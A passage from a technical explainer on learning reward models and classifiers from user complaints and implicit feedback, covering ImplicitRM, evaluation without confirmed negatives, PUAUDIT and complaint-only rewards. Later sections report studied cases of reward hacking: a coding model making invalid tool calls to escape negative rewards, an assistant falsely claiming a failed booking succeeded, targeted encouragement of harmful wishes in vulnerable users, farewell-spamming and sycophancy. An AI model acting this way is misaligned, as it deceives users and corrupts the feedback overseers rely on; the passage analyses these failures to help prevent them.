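*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* applies similar ideas to training a reward model. Its method, ImplicitRM, learns from signs of approval such as copying a response, so satisfied users are the labeled class. The chance that a satisfied user copies something depends on the conversation. The researchers point out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy part of a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

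ImplicitRM represents each case with two hidden variables. One is whether the user was satisfied, and the other is whether the user was "active," meaning ready to act on their opinion. A copy occurs only when both are true. This creates four groups:

| Group | Satisfied | Active | Copies the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
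| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

One small neural network estimates p, the chance that the user was satisfied, and later serves as the reward model. A second small network estimates t, the chance that the user was active. Both receive the same input, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response. The language model does not change during training.

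Each round of training starts by calculating the chance that each case belongs to each group. A copied response certainly belongs to the first. For an uncopied response, the chances of the other three groups are (1 − p)t, p(1 − t) and (1 − p)(1 − t), each divided by 1 − pt so that they add up to 1. With p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, these are 29%, 43% and 29%.

The first network then trains on this response as 43% satisfied and 57% dissatisfied, and the second trains on it as 29% active and 71% passive. The calculation repeats with the updated networks. The first network's update is the same as in steps 3 and 4 of SAR-EM, with the classes switched.

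#### Results

The researchers took ratings of helpfulness from HelpSteer, overall quality from UltraFeedback and severity of harm from PKU-SafeRLHF, all public datasets of rated responses. They split each set of ratings at the median into two classes, then simulated copying and hid the original ratings during training. Their main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true classes and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

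| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Non-negative PU learning | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM without the "positive and passive" group | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM with the activity network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Non-negative PU learning, which doesn't model differences in propensity, achieves most of ImplicitRM's improvement over the naive model on the first two datasets. ImplicitRM beat the best of the 15 other methods on each dataset by 0.03 to 0.05. Its advantage over the naive model was largest when few satisfied users copied anything. On UltraFeedback, the difference in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users copied something and about 0.10 when 90% did.

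The researchers also tested whether a better reward model leads to a safer assistant. They used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models for 20 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and learns to favor those with higher scores. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged whether their responses to harmful requests were safe. The table gives the share of safe responses on three collections of these requests. SelectMix, a method for learning from incorrect labels, was among the strongest competitors.

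| Assistant and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, naive | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SelectMix | 90.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, naive | 90.8% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, SelectMix | 95.8% | 95.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% |

ImplicitRM did best in all six comparisons. But the judge's instructions counted refusals as safe, so an assistant that refused every request would have scored 100%, and the researchers did not report whether the assistants remained helpful. The labels also came from ratings of harm, so the experiment shows that ImplicitRM can recover hidden safety ratings well enough to train on, but not that it can learn from users' behavior what satisfied them.

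#### Is the reward model unbiased?

The ImplicitRM paper proves that the method's training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But those probabilities come from the two networks that the method is training. An operator who already had the correct probabilities would know each user's chance of being satisfied and would not need the method.

ImplicitRM does not ensure that training reaches the correct probabilities. The likelihood of the observed copies depends only on p × t, which is the same problem SAR-EM has when it lacks separate propensity features. Any pair of networks whose product matches the copy rate leaves the training targets unchanged on average. One such pair sets t to 1 everywhere, which is the naive model. Another sets p to 1 everywhere, which treats every user as satisfied.

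The proofs in the appendix assume that satisfaction and activity are independent given the prompt and response. This allows the method to multiply p by t, but it doesn't determine either of them. The appendix contains no condition that would determine them, such as a restriction on the activity network's features or a kind of response that satisfies everyone. The two networks have the same design and play symmetrical roles in training, so the fit would be equally good if they swapped outputs. The "reward model" would then predict who copies things instead of satisfaction.

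The experiments can't show whether this matters in practice, because the simulation left out the problem that motivated the method. It made a user active with probability 1 if the response was in the better class and 0.5 otherwise. Dissatisfied users never copy, so the 0.5 has no effect on the data. The researchers then hid or restored copies at random to reach a chosen label frequency. All satisfied users were therefore equally likely to copy, which is the SCAR assumption. If the researchers applied the formula to the graded ratings before dividing them at the median, better responses would have drawn more copies. But even then, users would have been no less likely to copy a response in casual conversation than an equally good answer to a factual question.

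This also changes how to interpret the drop in R² in the test with the frozen activity network. The researchers take the drop as evidence that propensities differ between responses, but propensities don't differ in data where SCAR holds. More likely, the frozen network supplied the wrong constant.

It is less clear why ImplicitRM did so well. Its two networks may start with similar outputs and stay similar, so that each ends up near the square root of the copy rate. If 80% of users are satisfied with some kind of response and half of them copy it, the naive model's estimate is 40%, and the square root of that is 63%. Estimates for good responses would then be closer to the truth even though the method had learned nothing about who copies. This is one of the solutions in the proof by Gerych and colleagues, and it would rank responses incorrectly whenever ranking by copy rate would.

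An operator could make ImplicitRM more reliable by giving the activity network only a few features, such as the topic and whether the user is on a phone. The network then could not account for differences in quality between two answers on the same topic. The method would still need, for each topic, a kind of response that satisfies every user, or a survey of how many users were satisfied.

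## Checking the model without confirmed satisfied conversations

To test a classifier, an operator normally runs it on conversations it hasn't seen and counts its mistakes. An operator with only a complaint log can't do this, because the right answer is known only for users who complained. If the classifier flags a conversation without a complaint, it may have made a mistake or found a dissatisfied user who kept quiet.

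### Scoring a classifier against silence

The classifier in the earlier worked case flags 60% of complaints and 25% of all conversations. In a log of 10,000 conversations with 300 complaints, it flags 180 complaints and 2,320 silences. Its precision is the share of flagged conversations that left the user dissatisfied. An operator who treats silence as approval sets α to 0.03 and gets a precision of 180 / 2,500 = 7.2%. But if α is 0.3 and SCAR holds, the classifier flags 60% of the 3,000 dissatisfied conversations, or 1,800, and its precision is 1,800 / 2,500 = 72%. The operator has counted 1,620 of those 1,800 as false alarms.

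Counting silence as approval can make a perfect classifier score lower than one that never flags anything. If α is 0.3, a perfect classifier flags all 3,000 dissatisfied users, but 2,700 of them said nothing, so those flags count as errors. Its measured accuracy is 73%, compared with 97% for the classifier that never flags anything.

Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers that proposed PU methods. They found that 19 used accuracy as a metric, and they argue that researchers should use it less because a classifier can score well by putting everything in the larger class. In 42 of the papers, researchers hid some labels in a fully labeled dataset for training and then tested on the true labels. This gives exact scores, but only for artificial PU data. Five papers reported F1 using only real PU data, and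 none mentioned that these figures were estimates that depend on SCAR.

### What held-out complaints can measure

Recall is the share of dissatisfied users that a classifier flags. Under SCAR, the share of held-out complaints it flags is an estimate of recall. This estimate doesn't require α, but it may be imprecise. If the classifier flags 36 of 60 held-out complaints, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 48% to 72%.

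Precision does require α. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* gives the formula

precision = α × recall / Pr(flagged).

The numerator is the share of all conversations that the classifier correctly flags. The rest of its flags fall on satisfied conversations, so the share of satisfied conversations it wrongly flags is (Pr(flagged) − α × recall) / (1 − α). Here are both figures for the same classifier at four values of α.

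| Dissatisfaction rate (α) | Label frequency (c) | Precision | Satisfied users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 7.2% | 23.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 24% | 21.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 72% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.075 | 96% | 1.7% |

Uncertainty in recall makes precision uncertain too. With 60 held-out complaints and α = 0.3, the interval for precision runs from about 57% to 87%. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) extends this kind of reasoning to every threshold, using the positions of the labeled examples in the classifier's ranking to bound the false positive rate.

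The operator can correct the AUC in a similar way. Suppose a held-out complaint scores higher than a random conversation from the whole log 70% of the time. A share α of those random conversations also left the user dissatisfied, and a complaint outscores them only about half the time, however good the model is. The corrected AUC is (0.70 − α/2) / (1 − α), which is 0.79 at α = 0.3. At the same α, a perfect model would have an uncorrected AUC of only 0.85. The correction doesn't change the order of the models, so an operator who only wants to know which one ranks best doesn't need α.

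All of this assumes that every complaint is genuine. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* extends the formulas to data with false labels. If only 85% of the complaints are genuine and α is 0.3, the classifier's recall is about 70% instead of the measured 60%. The measured figure is too low because it counts false complaints, which the classifier seldom flags, since it flags only about 6% of satisfied conversations. The extended formulas assume that false complaints are a random sample of satisfied conversations. An operator whose false complaints are pasted error messages can't rely on the correction, because those messages come mostly from people writing code.

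#### Comparing classifiers without knowing α

Many PU researchers tune their models with a criterion that avoids α altogether. Bekker and Davis derive it from the product of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Substituting the formula for precision gives

precision × recall / α = recall² / Pr(flagged).

The operator can calculate the right-hand side from held-out data. Since α is the same for every classifier, the classifier with the highest value also has the highest product of precision and recall. A classifier that flags everything gets a value of 1, and a perfect classifier gets 1/α.

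This table compares the classifier from the worked case, here called "cautious," with a broader one.

| | Cautious | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints flagged (recall) | 60% | 80% |
| All conversations flagged | 25% | 40% |
| Recall² / Pr(flagged) | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Precision, if α = 0.3 | 72% | 60% |
| Accuracy, if α = 0.3 | 81% | 78% |

The broad classifier scores higher on the criterion, but the cautious one is more accurate. The better choice depends on how the operator will use the flags. Saunders and Freitas advise giving more weight to precision when following up each case is expensive, and to recall when missing a case has serious consequences. An operator who pays people to read flagged conversations would therefore prefer the cautious classifier, while an operator searching for rare but dangerous failures would prefer the broad one.

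### When some users complain more readily than others

If the complaint propensity varies, held-out complaints represent only the kinds of users who complain, and every measure above can be wrong. An example is the classifier that flags every coding conversation and nothing else in the two-topic log as originally described. The operator knows the correct α of 0.3 and assumes SCAR.

| Measure | Estimate from complaints | True value |
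|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 33% |
| Precision | 50% | 20% |
| Recall² / Pr(flagged) | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The true AUC is below 0.5, so the classifier ranks users worse than chance. The opposite classifier, which flags only factual conversations, is better on every measure, but its estimated recall is 17% and its value on the α-free criterion is 0.06. An operator who used held-out complaints to choose between the two would therefore pick the wrong one.

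If the operator knows the propensities, weighting each held-out complaint by 1/e(x), as in training, gives the correct recall of 33%. But the propensities have to come from good evidence, because testing with the same wrong propensities used in training will tend to confirm the error.

### Choosing settings without confirmed negatives

Researchers usually try several settings for training a classifier, such as how long to train and how fast to adjust the network, and keep those that do best on held-out validation data. Wang and colleagues point out that many PU papers use validation data with confirmed negatives, although PU learning is meant for cases where there are none. They make the same objection to another benchmark, *PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 methods on eight datasets.

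Their own benchmark tests two criteria that an operator could use. Proxy accuracy is 2α × recall plus the share of all conversations that the classifier doesn't flag. Its expected value is the true accuracy plus α, so with enough data the classifier with the highest proxy accuracy is also the most accurate. The cautious classifier's proxy accuracy is 0.36 + 0.75 = 1.11, and subtracting α = 0.3 gives the accuracy of 81% in the table above. Proxy AUC, the uncorrected AUC of labeled against unlabeled examples, doesn't require α. Both criteria assume SCAR.

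Wang and colleagues compared these criteria with selection by true labels. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly under the first definition of the positive class. VPU, P³MIX-E and Holistic-PU are PU methods published between 2020 and 2023.

| Method | Selected by proxy accuracy | Selected by proxy AUC | Selected by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative risk, corrected | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
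| VPU, no correction | 84.9 | 65.7 | 85.8 |
| P³MIX-E | 72.7 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2 | 50.0 | 81.8 |

For the corrected non-negative method, proxy accuracy and proxy AUC each work nearly as well as true labels. For P³MIX-E, proxy AUC selected a version that ranked images well, with an AUC of 92.6%, but had the F1 and accuracy of a classifier that labels every image positive. Proxy AUC measures only ranking, so it can't detect a bad threshold. It was still the better choice for ranking, since selecting by true accuracy gave a lower AUC of 89.6%. Proxy AUC therefore suits an operator who wants to review conversations starting with the worst, while proxy accuracy suits one who needs yes-or-no flags.

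Holistic-PU performs respectably when its settings are selected with true labels, but no better than guessing with either proxy. A paper that selected its settings with true labels could therefore report an accuracy that no operator could reproduce.

Proxy accuracy also depends on α, so the operator's choice of c can decide which classifier wins. With a complaint rate of 3%, the results for the cautious classifier, the broad one and one that never flags anything are as follows:

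| Assumed label frequency (c) | Highest proxy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Above 0.144 | Never flag anything |
| Between 0.08 and 0.144 | Cautious |
| Below 0.08 | Broad |

Having few complaints adds further uncertainty. At α = 0.3, the cautious classifier is three percentage points more accurate than the broad one. With 60 held-out complaints, the standard error of that difference is at least three points, so the operator could easily pick the wrong classifier. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark's datasets were small by modern standards. All of the datasets were constructed so that SCAR held.

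### Auditing labels from a language model

An operator could instead have a language model label silent conversations as satisfied or dissatisfied and test the classifier against those labels. But the language model makes mistakes too, so the operator would need a way to check its labels.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use PU learning to check a related kind of judgment. A language model, the judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. For some pairs, the researchers know which response a person preferred, and these human preferences are the labeled class. For the others they have only the judge's verdict, which a person might or might not agree with. Their method, PUAUDIT, looks for verdicts that don't resemble human preferences:

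1. Convert each response into a list of numbers with an existing reward model. Subtract the numbers for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, which gives a direction of preference.
2. Keep the most typical half or so of the human preferences.
3. Match a fixed fraction, m, of the judge's verdicts to the human preferences they most resemble. The technique, partial optimal transport, makes the total distance between matches as small as possible and leaves the rest unmatched.
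4. Reverse any verdict whose match is weak or missing.

The fraction m plays the same role as α and should be the share of verdicts that people would agree with. The researchers estimate this share from held-out pairs with human labels.

The tests of PUAUDIT used comparisons from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses. With Mistral 7B, a small model, as the judge, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the type of question. But this judge's agreement started at only 38% to 59%, and guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 6.9. For GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest judge, agreement rose from 78.0% to 80.0%.

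The results depend heavily on how the method represents responses. Across four judges, agreement averaged 69.4% before the audit and 73.9% after. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a general-purpose text model, EmbeddingGemma, PUAUDIT reversed every verdict and agreement fell to 30.6%.

The choice of m matters as well. In one test on programming questions, the judge agreed with people 78.1% of the time before the audit:

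| Fraction matched (m) | Verdicts reversed | Agreement after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 0.7 | 28.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.7% | 81.2% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 78.8% |

Zhang and colleagues' numbers only partly support their conclusion that performance isn't very sensitive to moderate changes in m and is best near the true share. The true share was presumably close to 0.78, but the best value tested was 0.9, where about two-thirds of the reversals were correct. At 0.7, fewer than half were correct, so the reversals did more harm than good.

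#### Could it check satisfaction labels?

PUAUDIT would need substantial changes to work on a complaint log. It compares two responses to the same prompt, which removes much of the influence of the topic, but a log usually contains only one response per prompt. An operator could instead compare single conversations with known complaints and reverse the "dissatisfied" label on any conversation that resembled none of them. In the two-topic log, where most complaints are about code, this would tend to reverse correct labels on factual conversations.

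The operator also couldn't estimate m from complaints. The language model may correctly label 90% of the users who complained, but this doesn't show how often it is right about users who kept quiet. The experiments avoided this problem by splitting human-labeled pairs at random, so the labeled pairs were representative.

The method could be more useful to an operator who asks some users which of two responses they prefer, because it was designed for that kind of data. A simpler way to check satisfaction labels is to survey a random sample of users and compare their answers with the language model's labels.

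### Four checks before using the model

An operator can run these checks on held-out data.

| Check | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract α × recall from the share of all conversations flagged | The result is clearly negative | α is too high, or SCAR is false |
| Compare the complaint share in each large group with c | A group's share is above c | c is too low, or SCAR is false |
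| Repeat the comparison of models with several plausible values of c | A different model wins | The choice depends on an unsupported value of c |
| Read a random sample of silent conversations, both flagged and unflagged | The share of dissatisfied users differs from the prediction | α, SCAR or the model is wrong |

The operator has to run the first check on held-out data because training can hide the problem. Li, Dai and colleagues note in *Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that the non-negative method's estimate of this part of the risk approaches zero.

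For the last check, the operator needs a prediction for each group. With α = 0.3, about 70% of the silent conversations that the cautious classifier flags (1,620 of 2,320) should come from dissatisfied users, as should about 15% of those it doesn't flag (1,080 of 7,380). Readers can recognize only dissatisfaction that leaves some trace, so finding less than the predicted share is inconclusive. Finding clear signs of dissatisfaction in 30% of the unflagged sample would show that the classifier misses far more dissatisfied users than its estimated recall suggests.

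Saunders and Freitas say that researchers should ideally learn the true labels of some unlabeled cases, at least those the model rates as very likely positive. An operator would do this by asking users whether they were satisfied. Asking only users in flagged conversations would test the model's precision but would not find the dissatisfied users it missed, so the survey should include unflagged conversations too.

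For example, the classifier that flags every coding conversation passes the first three checks at c = 0.1. The first check gives 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.25, which isn't negative. The complaint shares of 5% and 1% are both below c, and the classifier beats the one that flags only factual conversations at every value of c. But it predicts that only 9% of silent factual users are dissatisfied, while a survey that got honest answers from a random sample of them would find about 39%.

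## Using complaints as a reward

The most direct way to train an assistant on complaints is to give a response a reward of −1 if the user complained and 0 if not, then use reinforcement learning to raise the average reward. The operator can use the complaints themselves or the predictions of a reward model trained on them, but both methods count silence as success.

The earlier classifiers only modeled an existing log. Training on a reward changes the assistant's responses, which changes who complains in the next log.

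### What the complaint-only reward measures

From here on, let x stand for a prompt together with one response to it. The expected reward is

reward(x) = −Pr(C = 1 | x) = −e(x) × Pr(D = 1 | x).

The operator would rather use −Pr(D = 1 | x), which lacks the factor e(x).

If e(x) equals c for every response, all rewards shrink by the same factor and the responses stay in the right order. The scale still matters, because operators usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training doesn't produce strange text that happens to score well. Training then maximizes

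average reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β is the weight of the penalty. With the complaint-only reward, this is

−c × dissatisfaction rate − β × KL

 = c × [−dissatisfaction rate − (β/c) × KL].

Multiplying the whole expression by c doesn't change which model maximizes it. Using complaints instead of dissatisfaction therefore makes the penalty weigh 1/c times as much, or ten times as much when c = 0.1.

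The best model under this kind of objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1 (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). Suppose two equally likely responses dissatisfy 10% and 30% of users, and β is 0.1. Rewarding satisfaction itself raises the better response's probability from 50% to 88%, while rewarding the absence of complaints at c = 0.1 raises it only to 55%.

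Dividing the reward by c, or multiplying β by c, removes the difference. An operator who finds β by trial and error may make this correction without knowing c. But rescaling doesn't recover the missing information. If every user gave a verdict, the operator would need about 60 users per response to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two responses. With complaint rates of 1% and 3%, the operator would need about 760 users per response.

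### When the reward favors the worse response

If e(x) varies, ranking responses by complaints can put them in the wrong order. For example, response A might be code that crashes for one user in ten, while response B is a vague explanation that three in ten find useless but few complain about.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users | 10% | 30% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who complain | 50% | 10% |
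| Complaint rate | 5% | 3% |
| Expected reward | −0.05 | −0.03 |

B gets the higher reward although it dissatisfies three times as many users, because users dissatisfied with A are five times as likely to complain as those dissatisfied with B. The same happens whenever they are more than three times as likely to complain.

If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.01, training raises B's probability to 88%. The complaint rate falls from 4% to 3.2%, which an operator who watched only complaints would report as a 19% improvement, but the dissatisfaction rate rises from 20% to 27.6%.

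Differences between topics matter less here than they did for the classifiers. Training doesn't change which prompts users send, so the reward only has to compare responses to the same prompt. In the two-topic log, dissatisfied users complain 25% of the time about coding answers and 2.5% of the time about factual ones. The reward still ranks two answers to the same factual question correctly. But because so few dissatisfied users complain, the drift penalty weighs 4 times as much as intended for coding questions and 40 times as much for factual ones. Training would improve the coding answers and leave the factual ones, which dissatisfy twice as many people, almost unchanged.

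### When training changes who complains

The complaint rate is the share of users who are dissatisfied multiplied by the share of dissatisfied users who complain. Training can lower it by reducing either share, and halving one raises the reward as much as halving the other. Which share falls depends on which change training finds first. Answering a hard question correctly may require knowledge the model doesn't have, while discouraging a complaint may take only a change of tone.

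A response might discourage complaints by hiding a failure until the user has left, or by saying goodbye so the user doesn't reply.

A correction fitted to an old log doesn't solve this. Suppose the operator estimated the propensity before training, called the estimate ê(x), and divides the complaint reward by it. The expected reward is then

−(e(x) / ê(x)) × Pr(D = 1 | x).

This correction is accurate only while the true propensity to complain, e(x), equals the estimate, ê(x). If a new style of response makes dissatisfied users half as likely to complain, the corrected reward rises as if the style had halved dissatisfaction.

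The same error affects the operator's reports. Dividing new complaints by an old label frequency can overstate an improvement, as in the earlier example of severe and mild coding failures.

Training also tends to favor the responses for which the correction is most wrong. Where ê(x) is too high, the corrected reward is too high as well, so training makes those responses more common. Even if the overestimates and underestimates cancel out over the old log, they no longer cancel after this shift.

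A propensity model that uses only the topic is easier to estimate, but it misses changes in how the assistant responds. Adding features of the response could capture those changes in principle, but complaints alone don't determine the resulting propensity, and the old log may contain no responses in the new style. The experiments with ImplicitRM couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers simulated the copying before they trained the assistants.

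Collecting new complaints after each update keeps the complaint rate current, but that rate is still the product of the dissatisfaction rate and the share of dissatisfied users who complain. A survey can separate the two by estimating the dissatisfaction rate directly. If 400 randomly chosen users answer honestly after the update, the 95% interval is about 4 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30%.

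### Evidence from models trained on user feedback

None of the studies discussed here both trained an assistant on a complaint-only reward and surveyed silent users before and after, though several come close.

#### Failures that drop out of the data

The closest real case comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor releases a version of its coding model, Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards, and trains the next version on them. Each cycle takes about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two problems with this process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that the data science site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026.

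Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Discarded examples could still affect what the model learned, probably because ordinary attempts at hard tasks often earned negative rewards, which made them less probable. Broken calls earned no reward, so they gained some of the probability that the ordinary attempts lost.

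Composer's reward rose because its failures became less likely to enter the data, not because it failed less often. A reward based on complaints can rise the same way, except that users keep the failures out by staying silent, whereas a company's filter removed Composer's. The case also shows a risk of discarding silent conversations, as Peng and colleagues did with most neutral messages. If an operator does this after every update, a bad response that draws no reaction never counts against the model.

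The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. The number of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. This avoidance is hard to recognize in a single conversation because a question can be the right response to an ambiguous request.

In a test on live traffic, the training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. The drop in messages doesn't necessarily mean that fewer developers were dissatisfied, because it would also occur if the share of dissatisfied developers who wrote back fell from 10% to 9.7%. The increase in retained edits is evidence that fewer were dissatisfied, but Daily Dose of DS lists both measures as examples of the rewards used in training, so it may not be an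 independent check.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than benchmarks do, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. Each attempt to hack the reward then becomes something like a bug report. This is a good argument for failures that users notice and report, but it doesn't apply to a response whose reward is high because users don't report it.

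Avoidance can also be an improvement. Cursor also trained Tab, its code completion model, on live use, and the new version made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, so users would have rejected nearly all of the suggestions that the new version stopped making.

#### Failures that users can't see

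Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied deception directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations, kept those with the best and worst feedback, and trained Llama to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst.

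In one of the four settings, a user asks the assistant to book something, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users who hear about the error tend to give negative feedback. During training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the user might not want to go after all, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

Whether this is the complaint mechanism depends on when one measures dissatisfaction. A user who believes the false confirmation is satisfied at the time, so by the log's definition the assistant has reduced dissatisfaction. The user becomes dissatisfied on reaching the restaurant and finding no table, but the conversation is over by then. If D covers that moment too, the assistant has left the failure in place and made a recorded complaint less likely. The experiment also differs from a complaint-only reward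 because it used positive and negative ratings for training and didn't treat silence as approval.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it flagged as harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, this could stop the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the total.

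Another experiment tested what happens when only some users reward bad behavior. In a setting resembling therapy, 2% of users gave positive feedback when the assistant encouraged harmful wishes, and the assistant could see notes about each user's character. It learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and behave normally with everyone else. An operator who read 100 random conversations would find about two with harmful encouragement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

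A weakness of this work is that it relies on simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, though they consider it plausible for a minority. The experiments show what models can learn when such feedback exists, but they don't measure how common it is. Williams and colleagues also discuss concurrent work by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found early signs that models trained on human evaluations learn to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right. This problem is related, since the evaluators gave mistaken verdicts.

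#### More reactions without more help

Meta has tested a reward based only on approval, the reverse of a complaint-only reward, on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a response. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers coded every other message as 0, so silence counted as a lack of approval.

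They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the Love score, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. It had learned to do this because people often use a Love reaction to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one.

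However, farewells explain only a small part of the increase. If farewells kept their earlier reaction rate, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would raise Love reactions by about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, which some users may have liked. They didn't measure satisfaction separately, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from users being happier and how much from their being more inclined to react.

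Both versions trained on the Love score also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reward based only on complaints could have the same effect for a different reason, since a user who leaves after a farewell writes no complaint.

Before this training, the reward model had looked reliable. Across ten earlier models, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among real users. None of those models had been trained directly to get Love reactions. The result supports using such a score to compare ordinary updates, but it doesn't show that the score remains a good measure of satisfaction once models are trained to raise it.

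An older result in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* suggests that optimizing for a feedback signal can also make a chatbot more provocative. One of the paper's labeling rules counted a response by BlenderBot as good if the user replied at all. The researchers generated 20 candidate responses at a time and chose the one most likely to get a reply. The share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, while human judges liked the responses no better than before. Judging by the percentages, the samples probably had about 200 responses each, so chance could explain part of the increases.

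This rule treats leaving as failure, so it is nearly the opposite of coding silence as approval. It shows a related problem, which is that a response can change users' behavior without satisfying them. The choice of signal made a large difference. When the rule required a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial responses fell to 8.5%.

#### Responses that please at the time

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term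 feedback.

Flattery can raise the reward in a related way, by making users more satisfied at that moment without changing how readily dissatisfied users complain. OpenAI doesn't say that it coded silence as approval, and because it released several changes together, the effect of the thumbs data alone is unknown. The case still shows the risk of checking a model with the same kind of signal that trained it. Tests with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update although some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

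### The case for using complaints

Complaints have advantages over the alternatives because they cost nothing to collect and come from the people and tasks the assistant serves. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so training on real users avoids errors that a simulation would introduce. Paid annotators can judge many responses, but they don't know whether the assistant's code ran on the user's machine.

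A written complaint also often identifies the fault. An operator who reads "I asked for Python, not C++" knows what went wrong and how to fix it, while a thank-you message rarely identifies which part of the answer helped. A thumbs-down is less specific, but OpenAI notes that it usually means something went wrong.

Some evidence suggests that negative examples are especially useful in training. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training, one more negative example can improve a model's accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. A complaint could be this useful only if it correctly identifies a bad response, and unfair complaints don't.

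These advantages apply to the conversations that contain complaints. They don't depend on rewarding the other 9,700 conversations as successes, and some training methods avoid doing so.

### Training on complaints without rewarding silence

#### Separate labels for good and bad responses

Many methods for training on human preferences need pairs of responses to the same prompt, which a log seldom contains. KTO, the method that Liu and colleagues used to train directly on users' verdicts, needs only single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. For each response, it calculates

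r = log(new probability / starting probability),

and compares r with a reference value z₀, which estimates how far the model has drifted overall. The value of the response is

λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable, and

λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable,

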